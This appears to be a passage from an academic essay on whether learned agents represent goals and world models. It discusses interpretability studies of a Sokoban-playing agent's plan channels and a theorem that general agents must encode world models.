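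This is better evidence for McFarland's kind of goal than the maze network is. A set of numbers at a known place in the agent's memory represents its plan, and the agent uses these numbers when it moves. They represent pushes that have not happened yet, so they can't simply be a record of what is on the board. A plan to push a particular box to a particular target represents a state to be achieved, and changing the plan changes what the agent does.

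### A represented plan and an unrepresented cost

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how another agent of this type builds its plans. The agent's memory has 96 channels, some of which directly represent directions. If a "right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box to the right when the box gets there.

They called 59 of the channels path channels. When they repeatedly erased what these channels had stored, so that the channels had to start again from the current picture, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and to 37 randomly chosen path channels by 41.3 percent. The agent therefore relies on what it has stored in the path channels, not only on what it currently sees.

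Small sets of weights extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a path and erases it. When two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this understanding to improve the agent by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4, which let it solve a 40-by-40 level although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

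In training, the agent lost 0.1 units of reward for every step, and it tends to take short paths. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the activity for a path did not reflect the path's length, whereas an agent that represented the step penalty might have weaker activity for longer paths. The agent usually takes a short path because that path connects its box to the target first. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The agent thus saves time in the way McFarland's automaton model describes, because the penalty is implicit in how the mechanism works, even though the agent's plans are explicit.

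The agent's general aim of filling targets may also be implicit. The agent represents where the targets are and how each box will get to one, but neither study identified a separate representation of this aim. It may exist only in the weights that start new paths at target squares. If so, researchers could redirect a box by editing the memory, but they would have to change the weights to get the agent to solve a different kind of puzzle.

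Rajcic and Søgaard object to looking for goals inside networks because two systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms, and one system can contain several such mechanisms. They add that the environment partly determines what an agent's goal is. The first point is a serious problem for any single probe meant to detect goal-directedness in every system. It is less of a problem for the Sokoban studies, which make claims about particular networks and test them by intervening. Taufeeque and colleagues also found the same path-extending weights and competition between paths in four more agents they had trained separately.

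The maze network supports the point about the environment. Because the cheese was always near the top-right corner during training, nothing in that training distinguished going to the cheese from going to the corner. But once researchers moved the cheese, they could find out which activations the network used to pursue it.

### Why many goals require a model of the world

An agent can do little with a goal unless it knows something about how to reach it. The Sokoban agent had learned parts of a model of its world, such as where a box ends up after a push. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that any agent capable of pursuing a wide enough range of goals must have learned some model of its world. The paper contrasts this result with Brooks's view that intelligent behavior needs no explicit representation of the world.

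Their agents receive a goal along with what has happened so far, and choose an action. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as finding an engineer and then alerting her, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals. The goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or alerting an engineer. The agent need not be perfect. It only has to succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, for every goal up to depth *n*. Suppose an action leads to a certain next state with probability *P*. From the agent's choices alone, an observer can then calculate an estimate *P̂* whose error satisfies

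|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*)/((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.01 at depth 5,001.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or choices. For example, a robot might have to bet on the next ten pushes of a sticky door that opens 70 percent of the time. It can aim for the door to open more than *k* times or at most *k* times, and its first action commits it to one or the other. A good robot will choose "more than *k*" when *k* is 6, because that happens 65 percent of the time, and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7, because that happens 62 percent of the time. An observer who sees it switch at 7 can infer that the door opens on about seven pushes in ten, even if nobody can find that number in the robot.

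Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

The theorem makes the earlier argument about the lasagna cook and her fixed rules more precise. If the rules let her carry out almost any sequence of errands about as well as possible, an observer could figure out from the rules alone how the neighborhood works.

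For McFarland, containing that information is not enough to count as a representation. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model could be only implicit in the policy, as the 20 degrees is in the thermostat's table of "on" and "off". The theorem also does not show that trained agents represent goals, because it starts with agents that receive goals as an input.

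The original proof covered only deterministic agents that can observe the whole state of their environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents can only partly observe. Randomized agents must still learn about their environment, but the model an observer can extract from them is less accurate. The paper also shows that agents contain enough information to reconstruct a model even if they are competent at fewer goals than the original theorem required.

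The theorem does not cover agents that only have to bring about a state on their next step. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even if its policy reveals nothing about the probabilities in its environment. The theorem also does not cover the bird that compares *hr* with *ws*, for the more basic reason that it always lowers the same cost and nobody gives it new goals. Richens and colleagues suggest that an animal would need a world model if it had to succeed at many different multi-step tasks on the first attempt, perhaps because failure would kill it.
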